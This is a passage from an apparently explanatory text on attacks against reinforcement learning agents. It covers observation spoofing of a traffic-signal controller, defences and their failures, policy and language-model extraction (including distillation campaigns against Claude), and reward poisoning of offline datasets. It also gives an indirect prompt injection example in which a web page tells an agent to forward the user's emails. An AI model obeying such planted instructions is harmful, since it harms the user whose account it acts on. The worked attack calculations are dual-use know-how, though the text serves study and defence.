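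Newer attacks add memory and more realistic false images. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read the recent observations and the changes already made to them. The transformer chooses the next change by estimating how it will affect later reward. The paper compares this attack with older ones on several agents playing Breakout. The table shows one agent's average score over ten runs, where a lower score means a more damaging attack.

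| Attack on the Breakout agent | Score, policy known | Score, policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 427 | 427 |
| Gradient, every step | 41 | 130 |
| Timed by the agent's preference | 44 | 69 |
| Learned direction of attack (PA-AD) | 66 | 100 |
| He and colleagues' transformer | 7 | 20 |

The timed attack nearly matches the every-step attack when the attacker knows the policy, and outperforms it when the attacker doesn't. The ranking of the older methods is less certain. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-AD, reported that PA-AD beat previous attacks across many tasks, but here it does worse than the simple gradient attack when the attacker knows the policy. Researchers usually run competing methods themselves, and the settings they choose can affect the ranking.

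Sun and colleagues (2025) change the content of the image with a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures by removing noise in stages. They steer the model towards pictures that lead the agent into low-value actions. One version, SHIFT-O, can remove a pedestrian from a car's camera view and leave the rest almost unchanged. Another, SHIFT-I, replaces the scene with an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

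In the AirSim driving simulator, SHIFT-I cut an undefended agent's score from 40.3 to 6.2 when it attacked every step, and to 10.0 when it attacked a quarter of them. Attacking a quarter of the steps still requires access to the agent's observations at every step, because SHIFT-I keeps supplying imaginary images between attacks to stay consistent with the earlier ones. The agent never receives a true image.

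The value of good timing also varies between tasks. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) studied jamming, which blocks a controller's signals without faking them, against a conventional controller. To crash 95 per cent of simulated runs on two simple balancing tasks, a learned attacker needed slightly more jamming than one that jammed continuously from the start. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the learned attacker needed 31 time steps and the continuous one more than 80. An attacker limited to certain moments may still do lasting damage if the agent has memory. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings, tests this by altering every $n$th frame and checking whether the error carries over into later decisions.

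### What an attacker needs

The contents of $B(s)$ depend on how the attacker changes the observation, which may be through the sensor channel or through an object that the sensor misreads. A firm with five radios can shift the reported positions of five vehicles, but it can add phantom cars only if the receiver accepts reports from vehicles that don't exist. Many of the game experiments allow a very different attack, in which the attacker can make a small change to every pixel of a frame.

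The attacker also has to know the true state in time to use it. Sun and colleagues (2025) give their attacker the true state at every step, a clean copy of the environment, and full knowledge of the policy and its defences. To attack the junction controller, which makes a decision every ten seconds, the firm would need to see both queues and send its false reports before the next decision. The transformer attack suits such deadlines because it produces each change in a single pass through the network.

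Knowledge of the policy matters more for some attacks than for others. When He and colleagues withheld this knowledge, the gradient attack left the Breakout agent with 130 points instead of 41. Their black-box attacker could still train a substitute policy in the unattacked environment and alter the target's observations during the attack. A person on the pavement has neither kind of access, although watching the lights might help them build a copy of the policy to practise on.

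All these results come from simulation, including those for cars and drones. In 2021 Qu, Tang and Ma also simulated vehicles that send false reports to a learned traffic signal controller to shorten their own journeys, which is close to the haulage firm's plan. Sun and colleagues (2020) cite physical demonstrations of such attacks, but against image recognition systems, not reinforcement learning agents. Misreading one sign is different from losing return over a long series of decisions, in which later observations may correct the mistake.

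If the agent also retrains on false observations, they can change what it learns. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) argues that an attacker can cause this change by disturbing observations at random, without exact knowledge of the environment.

### Opponents that mislead by legal moves

An adversarial policy misleads an agent by making legal moves, so the agent's observations stay accurate. Gleave and colleagues (2019) trained such policies to beat fixed agents in simulated contests between two robots. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) notes that the method worked even against agents trained by playing against themselves, which should have prepared them for a range of opponents. Some winning opponents barely played the game. They fell over or moved strangely, and their victims lost their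 balance or failed to respond sensibly.

Go programs have the same weakness. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo judged to be safe until it was too late to save. KataGo received the full board position throughout, so the error lay in its judgement of an unusual position.

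In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs: training on examples of these positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Defending against one known opponent is easier in theory than defending against one known spoofer. An agent facing a fixed opponent still has an ordinary Markov decision process, because it sees the true state, whereas a fixed spoofer makes the process partially observable (Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The junction controller could learn to handle lorries that arrive in an awkward pattern, since it sees them correctly, but it can't tell from the current report alone how many cars are phantoms. The Go results suggest that defending against opponents is difficult in practice because new ones keep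 appearing.

### Text as an observation

An agent that reads text can face the same problem as the junction controller. Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to summarise a web page, and someone has added a line to the page telling the agent to forward the user's emails. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent will read. The observation is spoofed because the added line looks like a second request from the user, and the agent may act on it.

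In the state-adversarial model, the true state includes the user's request, and $\nu(s)$ is the text after the attacker's addition. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but its actions affect the user's real account. The attacker can get access much more easily than at the junction, because the agent's task includes reading text from strangers. The attacker only needs to publish or send something the agent will open.

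The permitted set $B(s)$ is harder to define for text than for images. Limiting how far each pixel can change keeps a scene roughly the same, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a good agent should then act differently. A defence that teaches the agent to ignore small changes in text would therefore make it worse at understanding it.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies the state-adversarial model to the safety of language models over long conversations. It concludes from the theorems of Zhang and colleagues (2020) that fixed safeguards can't guarantee robustness. This goes further than the theorems, which show that a fixed policy may not be best from every state, but whose bound on lost return still applies to fixed policies. For instance, a text agent with no permission to send email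 can't forward any, whatever instructions a web page contains.

### Defences and the attacks that beat them

Regularisation adds a penalty during training when a permitted change to the observation would greatly change the policy's choices. Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived the penalty from their bound on lost return. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level in 255 lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21. Two regularised agents still scored 21. On a simulated human-like robot, their strongest attack lowered an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but a regularised agent's only from 6,624 to 6,074.

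Training an agent on attacked observations can severely harm its performance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version of this training that periodically added altered states to the stored experience from which the agent learned. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked half the training steps of a one-legged hopping robot, its score without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors build up over a series of decisions, so a training attack that is too strong makes the task impossible to learn, while one that is too weak teaches the agent nothing useful.

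Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained the agent and a learned adversary in turn, so each could adapt to the other. They also gave the agent a memory of past observations and actions. The table compares this defence with regularisation on two simulated robots. For each agent, it lists the score without an attack, then the lowest score across six kinds of attack.

| Training method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
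|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Regularisation | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, with memory | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| All of these together | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

When there was no attack, regularisation alone roughly halved the HalfCheetah score, a large loss for an operator who is rarely attacked. Combining the defences lowered the score by about 13 per cent on HalfCheetah and 6 per cent on Ant. Memory didn't help without the special training, as those agents still scored below zero on both robots. The alternating method also has to train an adversary alongside every agent, and Sun and colleagues (2025) say methods of this kind need a lot of computation and don't scale to agents that work from images. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about computation in their survey.

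Certified bounds aim to cover every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has tried. One method calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every observation in $B(s)$. If the same action ranks highest throughout that range, no attack within the limit can change the agent's choice. An agent can perform well in tests without this guarantee. One of the regularised Pong agents scored 21 under attack but had no certified actions, so a better attack within the same limit might still have lowered its score.

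A certificate also holds only for the $B(s)$ that the defender chose. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds the robustness gap, the difference between a policy's value without an attack and its value under the worst one. The bound covers only observations within a fixed distance of the true state. An attacker who removes a pedestrian from an image may far exceed that distance, and the certificate then gives no protection.

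Several attacks have beaten agents with these defences. The learned adversary of 2021 cut the regularised Ant agent's score from 4,292 to 2,511. He et al. report that their attack lowered the scores of agents with adversarial training or regularisation, although older gradient and timed attacks had little effect on the adversarially trained ones. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that robustly trained agents remained vulnerable to changes that don't depend on the policy. SHIFT-O lowered a regularised Pong agent's score to −20.8 by attacking only a quarter of the steps.

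Some newer defences use the recent history of observations to reconstruct the true state. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two of these, both based on diffusion models. Attacks with small pixel changes had little effect against one of them in Freeway, but the SHIFT-I attack cut the agent's score in Pong to below −20 under both. The false images formed a plausible sequence, so checking them against the history did little to expose them.

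The junction attack can exploit the same weakness. Suppose the controller checks each report against a prediction based on the previous report and the last green. If the attacker keeps the four phantom cars in place from phase 1, the east reports run 9, 5, 7 and 4. The reports for phases 2 and 3 match the predictions exactly, and the phase 4 report differs by one car, which could easily be a late arrival. An attacker who waits until phase 3 needs only one false report, but that report is easier to detect because it shows the east queue four cars longer than predicted.

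A camera or a detector in the road could give the controller a count of the cars at the junction that doesn't come from the attacker. Sun and colleagues (2025) say that a single true state would expose SHIFT-I if the agent saw it before the attack succeeded. The operator would have to pay for the second sensor, maintain it and decide how much disagreement to allow, since two sensors will sometimes give different counts even without an attack. If the controller rejected any east report more than two cars above the camera's count, the attacker could add only two phantoms, too few to change any of the four decisions. To add more, the attacker would have to spoof the camera's count as well.

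## Model extraction by watching or querying a policy

Many spoofing attacks do more damage when the attacker knows the policy. The junction's operator keeps the policy file in a locked cabinet, but the lights are visible from the street, so someone on the pavement can build a copy of the policy from what they see. An attacker might want the copy itself or use it to practise other attacks.

### What an attacker can copy

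Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, distinguish a copy that performs as well as the original from one that behaves in the same way. In accuracy extraction, the copy has to earn about the same return, possibly through different choices. In fidelity extraction, it has to choose the same actions, including the original's mistakes. Over $T$ steps, the two requirements are

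$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big]\right|\le\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[d(a_{1:T},\hat a_{1:T})\big]\le\xi$$

Here $a_t$ is the original's action in state $s_t$, $\hat a_t$ is the copy's, and $d$ measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. The tolerances $\delta$ and $\xi$ set how good the copy has to be.

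A rival company that wants to sell its own traffic controller needs only a copy that performs as well as the original. The haulage firm needs a copy that makes the same decisions, because it wants to know when these particular lights will change. A controller that ran the junction equally well by a different rule would give its drivers the wrong times.

An attacker might also want the parameters, the numbers inside the network. Chen and colleagues don't try to recover them. Different parameters can produce identical outputs, and some units in a network never affect the output at all, so an attacker can't work out the exact parameters from behaviour. They would have to steal the file from the operator or a supplier.

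### Copying as imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a program on an expert's demonstrations. Researchers developed it mainly to learn from people, but the expert can also be someone else's policy. Chen and colleagues prove that a good enough imitation algorithm is also an extraction attack if the attacker searches the same class of policies that the original came from.

In the simplest form of imitation, the attacker trains a network to predict the recorded action from each recorded state. This works well in states like those in the records. But once the copy is in control, one wrong choice can lead to a state that the original never visited, where the copy has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

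Suppose a copy errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the original visits. If the original stays in control and the copy only predicts its actions, the copy makes $\epsilon T$ mistakes on average in $T$ decisions. If the copy is in control and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of wrong decisions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]\ \le\ \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

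With an error rate of 2 per cent over 100 decisions, the copy makes 2 mistakes when it only predicts the policy's decisions and, in the worst case, about 57 when it controls the system itself. Mistakes compound less at a junction, because a wrong decision leaves a few extra cars waiting and the next green light can usually clear them.

The haulage firm can avoid most of the problem because it only uses its copy to predict what the lights will do next, given the real queues. The original controller still runs the lights, so the copy keeps seeing familiar states. A rival who installs the copy at another junction faces the full problem. The formal definition by Chen and colleagues doesn't account for this problem, because it compares the two policies' rewards on the same sequence of states. Their experiments partly compensate by letting the copy act in the environment while it learns.

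### Watching and querying

An attacker who can query a policy chooses its inputs. A customer who rented the junction software could enter a queue of thirty cars, then remove one car at a time to find where the output changes. The customer could also enter the states that the copy had drifted into and see what the original would do there.

An attacker who only watches sees only the states that happen to arise. A queue of thirty might form twice a year, and a good controller prevents many of the states that would show how it handles a crisis. Watching takes even longer if the controller chooses its actions randomly. If it switches with a probability of 0.9 in some state, estimating that probability to within about 0.03 takes roughly 100 observations of the state. An attacker who can query the controller can query that state 100 times, but one who only watches has to wait for it to recur or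 combine observations from similar states.

The junction makes 8,640 decisions a day, and a watcher can see all of them. But the watcher also has to record what the controller observed. A receiver on the pavement could collect the same radio messages as the controller's receiver in the cabinet, unless the vehicles encrypt them. A camera records only the true queues, not the messages, so whenever a message is wrong, the watcher pairs the controller's action with an observation the controller never received.

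Some attackers fall between these two positions. The attacker in the study by Chen and colleagues can run the agent in its normal environment from different starting points, but can't set the state directly. The haulage firm could send its five lorries down the side road to create a queue and watch how the controller handles it.

### Three early experiments

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied agents trained on CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 decisions without interfering, and also saw the rewards and had a copy of the environment. The attacker first trained the copies to match the recorded decisions, then trained them further in the environment. After 100,000 training steps the copies didn't yet play optimally, but they were good enough for planning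 attacks. At the junction's pace, 5,000 decisions would take about fourteen hours to collect, though traffic control may well need more examples than CartPole.

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker no information about the policy's design or training. Because different training algorithms produce different patterns of behaviour, their attack began by identifying the algorithm from the agent's actions. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 sequences of 200 actions from every agent, and used these to train a classifier. In CartPole, it identified the correct algorithm 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54 per cent for one algorithm to 99 per cent for another.

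The researchers split the recorded sequences into training and test sets at random, so sequences from one agent could end up in both, which would inflate the classifier's measured accuracy. Its accuracy still averaged between 72 and 80 per cent on agents trained with different learning rates, for longer, or with an extra network layer.

The attacker then trained a copy with the identified algorithm. This involved training a second network to distinguish the copy's sequences of states and actions from the original's, while training the copy to make them harder to distinguish. The attacker repeated this until a copy earned as much reward as the original, which took two attempts in one example. When the attacker used the wrong algorithm, the copy never earned as much. For one of the two algorithms tested, the copy's action probabilities nearly matched the original's in 97 per cent of states,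 whereas a separately trained agent often behaved quite differently. The paper's introduction claims this fidelity "for various tasks and algorithms", but the measurements come from CartPole alone.

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the attacker's access to the environment. Their attacker could read and alter the images sent to an agent playing one of four Atari games, and in some cases could also see the agent's actions, its rewards or both. The substitute model it could train depended on what it saw. An attacker that saw the actions trained a model to predict the agent's next move. One that saw the rewards but not the actions trained a model to predict future reward, and one that saw only the images trained a model to predict the next image.

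The training schedule implies that the attacker needed about five million recorded decisions, if every batch was new. Recording that many at the junction would take about twenty months. Copying a policy that takes images as input requires far more examples than copying one that takes a few queue lengths, so this figure is probably a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to copy a traffic controller. All three studies attacked game-playing agents in simulation, with clean records and no operator trying to stop the attack.

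### Practising attacks on the copy

An attacker can read a copy's parameters, and so can run attacks on the copy that require full knowledge of a policy. If these attacks transfer, meaning that a false observation designed to fool the copy also fools the original, extraction turns a black-box target into something close to a white-box one.

Even a crude copy of the junction controller's policy could help an attacker. Suppose the attacker has worked out that the controller favours the longer reported queue, and there are eight cars on the north road and five on the east. They would know that adding three phantom cars to the east road would only tie the queues, and that they need a fourth to change the decision.

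Behzadan and Hsu measured transfer by slightly altering observations so that the copy changed its action, then showing the same altered observations to the original. The table gives the average number of times per 500-step episode that the original also changed its action. DQN, A2C and PPO2 are the algorithms that trained the three originals.

| Decisions the attacker recorded | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
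|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

With 5,000 recorded decisions, about a third of the steps in an episode produced a successful transfer, but with 1,000, the attack on the DQN agent almost never worked. The attacker also had a copy of the environment and could have trained an unrelated policy there. Behzadan and Hsu cite earlier work in which false observations transferred between policies trained in the same environment, but they don't report how well attacks built using an unrelated policy would have done. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the transfer comes from copying.

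They also used the copies to choose when to attack. Six to eleven false observations per episode were enough to lower the original policy's score by more than 477 of a possible 500 points. This test assumed that every false observation would cause the intended wrong action, so it measures how well a copy helps with timing but provides little evidence about whether the spoofing would work.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in Pong with 1,000 false images from each substitute. Images designed on a copy succeeded more often than those designed on agents trained with other algorithms, though the paper shows this gain only in a chart. The cause is again unclear, because the copies differed from the other agents both in imitating the target and in sharing its algorithm.

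The snooping study by Inkawhich and colleagues has a better baseline: a substitute of the same type as the target, trained separately in the same environment. Attacks built with the imitators did about as much damage in all four games, although the imitators used a different network design and the attacker never had access to the environment. Copying made the attack possible for someone who couldn't train an agent at all, but didn't make it stronger than independent training would have.

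This also suggests that identifying the algorithm matters less for spoofing than for stealing performance. Inkawhich and colleagues think the substitute only has to rely on the same image features as the target. Substitutes that predicted rewards usually needed larger changes to the image to do the same damage. Those that predicted the next image did even worse, except in Breakout, where the next image follows almost entirely from the agent's own move.

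A copy only approximates the original policy, so attacks designed on it can be less effective against the original. An attack that refined each false image over several steps did no better than a one-step attack, probably because it exploited quirks of the copy that the original didn't share. In the Breakout comparison by He and colleagues, the gradient attack also did much less damage when the attacker had only a substitute. A copy also doesn't help an attacker who can't alter the original's observations.

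### Distillation of language models

The largest reported extraction campaigns involve language models. A language model can count as a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Developers often train these models partly by reinforcement learning. Customers usually use them through an online service, so an attacker can choose every input.

In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies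 got access through resellers running large networks of accounts.

DeepSeek used some of the queries to have Claude grade responses against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This copies Claude's judgement of responses, and a new policy can be trained on it without imitating Claude's own answers.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, payment and account data, and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their services. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome as a competitor and a supporter of restrictions on chip exports to China.

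The reported numbers have grown since. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, covered a further accusation in June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names at least seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12 million in fourteen days of July to DeepSeek.

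Other developers and the US government have made similar claims. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In an April 2026 memo, the White House blamed actors based mostly in China for campaigns against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including the three from February. According to MeriTalk, the targets were versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records, which makes their advisory hard to count as an independent check.

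The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and told journalists that China takes the protection of intellectual property seriously. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who argues that distillation is a common way to compress models and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report later named among the seven.

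Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and objects only to doing it covertly and without permission. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied that Anthropic was "guilty" of taking data for training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*. If he is right, Anthropic is in a weak position to complain, but that wouldn't mean it consented to the copying of Claude. If the February account is accurate, the campaigns count as extraction. They also fit poorly with Siva Kumar and colleagues' view that model stealing breaks no access rules, because the user accounts involved were allegedly fraudulent.

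None of these counts measures the quality of the copies. ASIS International quotes the White House memo's warning that such products can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at much lower cost, which would be accuracy extraction on a limited set of tasks. Anthropic is concerned about safety because it expects the copies to lack Claude's refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which would mean poor fidelity outside those tasks.

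### Whether retraining makes a copy stale

If the junction's operator retrains the controller tonight, a copy based on today's lights will be out of date. The three early experiments don't measure how much this matters, because each attacked a policy that stayed fixed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign against Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The newer model was evidently worth copying, and the switch delayed MiniMax very little, but this doesn't show how quickly the data from the older model lost its value.

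An operator who keeps old policies could measure part of the effect. Suppose Monday's and Friday's policies choose different actions in 3 per cent of a fixed set of states, and the attacker's copy differs from Monday's in 2 per cent of those states. The copy then differs from Friday's in between 1 and 5 per cent of them. The attacker could also notice the drift by comparing the copy's predictions with each day's lights, and could use the same records to update the copy.

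How quickly a copy stops being useful should also depend on its purpose. The haulage firm loses something with every wrong prediction. A spoofer may lose much less, because false observations designed for one policy can also work against another trained separately in the same environment, and successive versions of one controller probably have more in common than that. Retraining often enough to keep copies out of date would be an expensive defence against spoofing, and no measurements yet support it.

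### Defences

Limiting how many queries each account can make works only if the attacker has few accounts. The February campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges per account in total. Alibaba's averaged about 43,000 per account over three months, or about 470 a day, which a business customer might plausibly send. Stricter checks on who can open an account raise the attacker's costs, but resellers weaken those checks. A congressional report cited by ASIS International found that Chinese companies kept their access to American models through intermediaries after the developers tightened their controls.

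Providers monitor for signs that many accounts serve one purpose. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction, which let Anthropic link them to one campaign.

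An attacker can make extraction traffic look more ordinary. One reseller mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude without telling those customers. Because these questions come from real users, their content does little to help a monitor detect extraction. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning agents. Their attacker only runs the agent in normal states, so checks on query patterns that were designed to detect attacks on image classifiers are of little use.

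Monitoring may still push an attacker towards an easier target. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A person watching the traffic lights at the junction sends no queries, so there is nothing to monitor.

Restricting the output gives the attacker less to learn from. A service can return only the chosen action and hide the probabilities, but the attack by Chen and colleagues used only actions. Language-model developers can hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which is valuable training material. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude reveal this reasoning, and Moonshot got around the protections by replaying material between sessions. An owner can't hide an output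 that the system exists to display, such as a green light.

Adding randomness to a policy makes it harder to imitate. Behzadan and Hsu proposed letting an agent choose at random among actions whose expected loss stays below a set limit. They didn't test the idea, and their printed procedure reverses the comparison, so it would admit the actions with high losses. The limit also restricts what the defence can hide. If switching the lights has an expected return of −56 and holding them −79, a controller with a limit of 5 always switches. It acts at random only when the options have nearly equal expected returns, and a thief who guesses wrong in those cases loses little too. The defence would therefore hinder the haulage firm's predictions more than a rival's attempt to match the junction's performance.

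A watermark is meant to let the owner of an agent prove afterwards that it was copied. In the scheme that Chen and colleagues tested, the owner trains the agent to respond in a set way to a few strange states that never occur in normal use, then checks whether a suspected copy responds in the same way. Their copies matched the watermarked agents in the normal CartPole environment but failed the ownership check for all three algorithms tested. The attacker had recorded only ordinary play, so the copies' training data didn't include the strange states or the responses to them. A watermark in common states would be harder to leave out of a copy, but it would make the junction controller take some odd actions in everyday traffic, and drivers would wait longer.

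## Data poisoning of a fixed dataset

Data poisoning changes the junction's policy, which model extraction only copies. The simplest case is offline reinforcement learning, because the dataset is fixed. Suppose the city saves a month of the junction's logs and trains a new controller on them. An attacker with access to those files can change them until training starts. Unlike someone attacking an agent that keeps learning, this attacker can't then respond to what the controller has learned.

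### What an attacker can change

Each row of the dataset holds an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, and an attacker can falsify any of them. A false reward makes an action look better or worse than it was. A false observation attaches a true outcome to the wrong traffic conditions, and a false action credits the outcome to a choice the controller didn't make. A false next observation can teach the learner incorrect transitions, such as that holding the green on the main road clears the side road. Some datasets replace numerical rewards with preference labels, which record which of two responses a person preferred, and an attacker can reverse these labels.

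Attackers also differ in what they want the agent to learn. Someone trying to embarrass the city might only want a low return, while another attacker might want a particular policy, with a chosen action for every state. The haulage firm needs only one wrong action in a few states, such as an early switch when its lorries are waiting on the side road at six in the morning. The controller would behave normally the rest of the time, so its average return would barely fall.

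### Editing rows and adding rows

A small example with one traffic state and two actions shows how much data an attacker has to change. Action A holds the green light and action B switches it. The reward is 1 if the queues shrink and 0 otherwise. The dataset has 100 rows for each action, with an average reward of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The learner picks the action with the higher average, which is A, and the attacker wants it to pick B.

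If the attacker can edit rewards, each edit either turns one of A's 1s into a 0 or one of B's 0s into a 1. With $x$ edits to A and $y$ to B, the attack succeeds when

$$\frac{70-x}{100}<\frac{50+y}{100}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x+y>20$$

Twenty edits produce a tie, so the attacker needs 21. If the attacker can only add rows, and adds $k$ rows in which A earns 0, the condition is

$$\frac{70}{100+k}<\frac{50}{100}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k>40$$

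The attacker now needs 41 rows, because A's seventy successes stay in the dataset and the new failures only dilute them. If the attacker also adds some successes for B, the total falls to 39. The attacker could also delete rows.

| Change to the dataset | Fewest rows | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit rewards (11 for A, 10 for B) | 21 | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| Delete failures of B | 29 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
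| Add 30 failures of A and 9 successes of B | 39 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
| Add failures of A only | 41 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| Add successes of B only | 67 | 0.700 | 0.701 |

An attacker needs to edit about half as many rows as they would need to add, but edit access is usually harder to get. Editing requires breaking into the database or already working with it, whereas every driver who passes the junction adds to the log. A driver can't choose the controller's action, though, so adding 41 failures of A would mean waiting for the controller to choose A and then making the queue grow.

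Both numbers increase with the size of the dataset. With 1,000 rows for each action, the attacker would need 201 edits or 401 additions. Both numbers also depend on rewards being limited to 0 and 1. If the training program accepted any number, changing one of A's successes to −20 would lower A's average to 0.49. Checking the range of rewards therefore increases the number of rows the attacker must edit from one to 21.

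### Finding the smallest change that produces a chosen policy

The example has one state and ignores future rewards. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extends the calculation to a full decision process. The attacker has the whole dataset, knows the learning algorithm and can change only the rewards. The learner estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P$ by counting and the reward $\hat R$ for each state and action by averaging, then works out the best policy for those estimates.

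The attacker chooses a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change from the true rewards $r^0$ to false rewards $r$ that makes the learner adopt it:

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\quad\text{such that}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\ \ \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\text{where}\quad Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

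The condition requires the target action to beat every other action in every state by a margin $\varepsilon$, which rules out ties. $\alpha$ sets how the attacker measures the changes to the rewards. With $\alpha=1$, the measure is the sum of their absolute values, and the solution tends to alter few rows. With $\alpha=2$, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which favours many small changes. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best possible attack.

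Ma and colleagues proved that a solution always exists if every state and action appears in the data at least once. The attacker can give every target action a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and every other action a reward of $-\gamma\varepsilon$, so that the target actions have a value of $\varepsilon$ and the others a value of 0. This attack is crude, but it shows that false rewards alone can teach this learner any policy.

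They also bounded the cost of the best attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of beating the best alternative by the margin. Let $T$ be the number of rows, and $n_{\min}$ the number of rows for the rarest combination of state and action. Then

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

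The small example fits this formula. It has 200 rows and no future steps, so $\gamma$ is 0. With $\alpha=1$ and a margin of 0.01, $\Delta$ is 0.21 and the upper bound is 21, which matches the number of edits needed. For longer problems, the bounds are far apart. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, they differ by a factor of 19 before accounting for the number of rows.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. The attacker wanted it to take a different route and left its actions elsewhere unchanged. The total change to the rewards had a size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the true rewards, both measured with $\alpha=2$. In another experiment, the learner controlled a simulated vehicle and was trained on 400 logged steps. A change of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the true rewards, made it drive to the attacker's destination instead of its own. This learner can adopt only certain policies,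 so the attacker first had to choose a target policy from among them.

### How a false reward spreads

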